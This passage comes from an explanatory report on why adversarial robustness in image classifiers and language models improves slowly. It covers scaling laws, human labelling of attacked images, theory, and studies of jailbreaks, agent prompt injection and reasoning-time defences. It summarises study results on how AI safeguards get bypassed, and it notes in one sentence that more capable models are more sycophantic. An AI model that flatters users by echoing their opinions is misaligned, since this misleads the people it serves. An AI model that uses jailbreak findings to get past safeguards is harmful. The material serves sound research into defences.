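The best fit was A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. The formula also predicted the losses for two datasets left out of the fit.

The exponents α and β are small, so progress takes much larger networks and many more images. Halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training computation grows with the product of network size and the number of images, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much. Each step of adversarial training also takes about nine times as much computation as a step of ordinary training, mainly because the trainer runs a ten-step attack on every image.

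Progress was slow partly because researchers used computing power inefficiently. According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third the size on more images, and it scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder.

To estimate the highest accuracy that scaling could reach, they converted losses to accuracies with a straight line fitted to their results: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L, where L is the loss. With perfect images and unlimited model size and data, the loss is 0.48 and the accuracy is about 90%. With the best generated images they had, the limit is about 84%.

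They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations even with perfect images, which would keep 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024 running for about 3,000 years. Their record model used just over 10^21 operations.

The 10^30 figure extrapolates to billions of times more computation than any run used for the fit. The limit of 90% is also approximate. A more complex formula fitted to the same experiments gives a lowest possible loss of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87%. Both formulas describe only wide residual networks trained in one way, so a better architecture or training method could change both the limit and the amount of computation needed.

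### Attacked images that people misread

A limit below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or in the benchmark. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. The three averaged about 64% accuracy, about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions of the same images. If they had classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, they would have scored 90.46% on the full test set, close to the formula's limit.

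The 8/255 limit on the attacker is supposed to ensure that a person still sees the same object. But Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the attacked images, or 7.3% of the test set, no longer fitted their labels. They counted a label as valid if one person chose it with high confidence, or if at least two of four classifiers (three people and GPT-4) chose it. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced something that looked like a different class, such as a horse that looked like a dog, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images were too unclear to classify.

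The test was small, and all three participants worked on the project. The attack targeted the network, so the 90% doesn't measure how people would do against an attack designed for them. The share of invalid images could also grow as networks improve, because earlier experiments by other researchers found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

Even so, 100% is the wrong ceiling for this benchmark. With a ceiling of 90%, the gap shrank from 23.4 points in June 2022 to about 15 points in June 2025. That is a reduction of more than a third, compared with a quarter if the ceiling is 100%.

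However, a large gap remains between 74% and 90%. Removing the invalid images from the test raises the network's score to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%, which are still 17 points apart. The invalid images account for 28% of the network's errors. They also can't explain why the record stalled in the first year of the forecasts, when it was more than 20 points below the ceiling.

### Theoretical explanations

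One theory is that robust models need much more data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simplified problem in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. They showed that learning to classify the points robustly can take on the order of √d times as many examples as learning to classify them without attacks, where d is the number of values in each input. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. This figure is only an illustration, because real images don't form bell-shaped clouds. But when Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of real image datasets, the networks also needed far more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than on unaltered images.

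The later records fit this theory well, since most of them depended on millions of generated images. But more data doesn't always close the gap between robust and ordinary models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases where extra training data lowers a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and cites an earlier proof that extra data can widen the gap.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that robustness and accuracy can conflict. In their example, each input has one feature that usually matches the label and many that are only weakly related to it. A classifier that combines all the weak features is almost always right, but an attacker can reverse them all at once by shifting each one slightly. A robust classifier has to ignore them and rely on the single strong feature, so it makes more mistakes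 on unaltered inputs.

This proves that a conflict is possible, but not that real images have this structure. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that they don't. In standard image datasets, pictures from different classes are far enough apart that the attacker's permitted changes can't make them overlap, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. The paper therefore attributes the trade-off to current training methods. The CIFAR-10 records partly support this, because the 2023 record holder improved on its predecessor in both clean and robust accuracy. The invalid images complicate the argument, though, because a classifier could in principle give a horse that now looks like a dog its original label, but few people would consider that good vision.

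A third explanation concerns the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on how sharply a model's output must change as its input changes. Mathematicians call the maximum rate of change the Lipschitz constant, and a small constant means that small alterations can't affect the output much. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the law is:

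Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of values in each input and p is the number of parameters. A model with about n parameters can usually fit n examples, but the law implies that fitting them smoothly takes about nd parameters.

The proof makes three main assumptions. First, the labels contain some noise, and the model fits the training data so closely that it fits part of that noise. Second, the model's parameters are bounded and affect its output smoothly. Third, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of them stays close to its average value for nearly all inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) relaxes the third assumption by extending the law to other input distributions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs, such as the ten class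 scores of a CIFAR-10 network.

The law explains the CIFAR-10 record less well than the need for data does. For the 50,000 real training images, nd is about 154 million, and Bartoldson and colleagues' largest networks had more parameters than that. A large enough p makes a smooth fit possible, but training may not find one. Generated images greatly increase n, but a network that sees each image once may not fit the noise in the labels, in which case the law doesn't apply.

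### Research effort

The slow rise in robustness is hard to attribute to a shortage of researchers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's summary of the field: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". This is too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the best robust accuracy rose from about 46% in 2017 to about 75% in 2025.

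Most academic groups also can't afford the computing power for large-scale adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues describe a 2024 project, AdvXL, that trained a model with about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. The model reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset with larger images and 1,000 classes, and improved on earlier work by more than ten points. The attacker's limit was 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, so the score isn't comparable with CIFAR-10 scores. Still, the size of the gain suggests that earlier models were well short of what known methods could achieve with more computation.

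### Whether robustness comes with capability

Steinhardt's contrast between capabilities and safety assumes that robustness doesn't simply improve as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on a wide range of safety benchmarks. The paper's title is its term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers, was also the lead author of the 2021 agenda that treated robustness as a safety problem.

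For language models, they collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, and put them on the same scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then compared how capability and each safety benchmark ranked the models by calculating the Spearman correlation between the two. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to be less safe. For vision models, the capability score was accuracy on ImageNet.

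| Test of robustness | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Naturally difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Text questions chosen because they fooled older models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Altered text (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Text with stronger alterations (AdvGLUE++) | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Automated jailbreaks, two kinds | −28.4% and −42.8% |
| Pixel changes of up to 8/255 on ImageNet (PGD) | −41.8% |

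A jailbreak is an input designed to make a chat model break its rules. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low.

The results depend on whether the test is fixed or the attack adapts to the model. ImageNet-A and ANLI are fixed sets of examples that were difficult for older models, and better models get more of them right. The PGD attack, the closest in the table to the CIFAR-10 test, searches for weaknesses in the specific model being tested. On that kind of test, Ren and colleagues found no sign that greater capability improves robustness.

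The negative correlations are weaker evidence that capability reduces robustness. With 26 models, a rank correlation must be stronger than about 39% in either direction to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and only one of the three jailbreak correlations meets that threshold. The PGD correlation comes from 63 models, all adversarially trained. Developers can tune this training to favour clean or robust accuracy, which could produce a negative correlation even if better methods were raising both.

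In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues found a similar benefit from scale on tests that don't adapt to the model. They tested 36 vision models on images with visible changes, such as geometric patterns, blurring and artistic styles. On average, the attacks' success rate was 13.4 points lower for a tenfold increase in model size and 3.2 points lower for a tenfold increase in training data. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so these simple trends don't fully separate the two effects.

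Ren and colleagues found the same variety in other areas of safety. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined rose closely with capability, with a correlation of 81.2% for a widely used test of truthfulness. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back, got worse in more capable models. One robustness score is therefore a poor guide to safety in general.

### Size and training in language models

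Language models are a useful comparison because their capabilities have grown much faster than those of CIFAR-10 classifiers. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied two families of models, the larger of which ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on classification tasks such as spam detection, without any safety training, and then attacked them.

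Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. On the task of judging whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the task of comparing the lengths of two words.

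Adversarial training was much more dependable and reduced the attacks' success rate to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each example took more to process. At every size Howe and colleagues studied, the attacker gained if attacker and defender both doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues well beyond the sizes tested.

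Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the same data and found that the computation a defence needed to bring the attacks' success rate below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent was 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation for its defence but about ten times as much for its initial training, so the defence becomes a smaller share of the total. This is encouraging, but it applies to one kind of defence on simple classification tasks.

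Two other studies from 2026 found that size helped under certain conditions. In *Risk Under Pressure*, one type of attack took 20 times as much computation to break a model with 7 billion parameters as to break one with half a billion, but another type took only 2.8 times as much. *Bigger Is Safer* compared 21 models that had to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Models that couldn't do the task well had almost no robustness, and among the rest, robustness generally rose with capacity.

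Tests of AI agents, which use tools and act on a user's behalf, show a weaker relationship between capability and robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported little or no consistent correlation between the two in a large public competition. In another competition, with 464 participants and 13 models, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. *INFUSE* (2026) found that newer or more capable models were not consistently more robust, and GPT-5 did worse than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

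Targeted work by developers seems to improve robustness the most. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a 40-fold difference between models in the effort needed to get past their safeguards for certain harmful requests. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said that greater capability brings only a small improvement, and attributed the large gains to companies' investment in extra training and in separate systems that flag harmful conversations. The institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to its summary, *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*.

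### More computation at answer time

Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and developers can let them do so for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes the models more robust without adversarial training for the tasks involved. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, attacks usually succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

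Extra reasoning helped less consistently when the rules were ambiguous. In one test of harmful requests, it made little difference because attackers could find wordings that did not clearly break the rules. When 40 human testers tried to get a model to violate its content policies, they needed an average of 11 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and about 23 at the highest, but the average did not rise steadily in between.

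Zaremba and colleagues also tested images with altered pixels, and longer reasoning improved the model's accuracy on them. But those images were designed to fool a different model, so the test was much easier than the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when the reasoning was hidden. When the intermediate steps were exposed, longer reasoning made the models less robust. In the 2025 agent competition, turning on reasoning helped one model slightly, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to another.

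*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles what the model saw in training, which would explain these mixed results. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust, for instance through adversarial training, benefited most. If this holds generally, longer reasoning will add to the effect of adversarial training but won't replace it.
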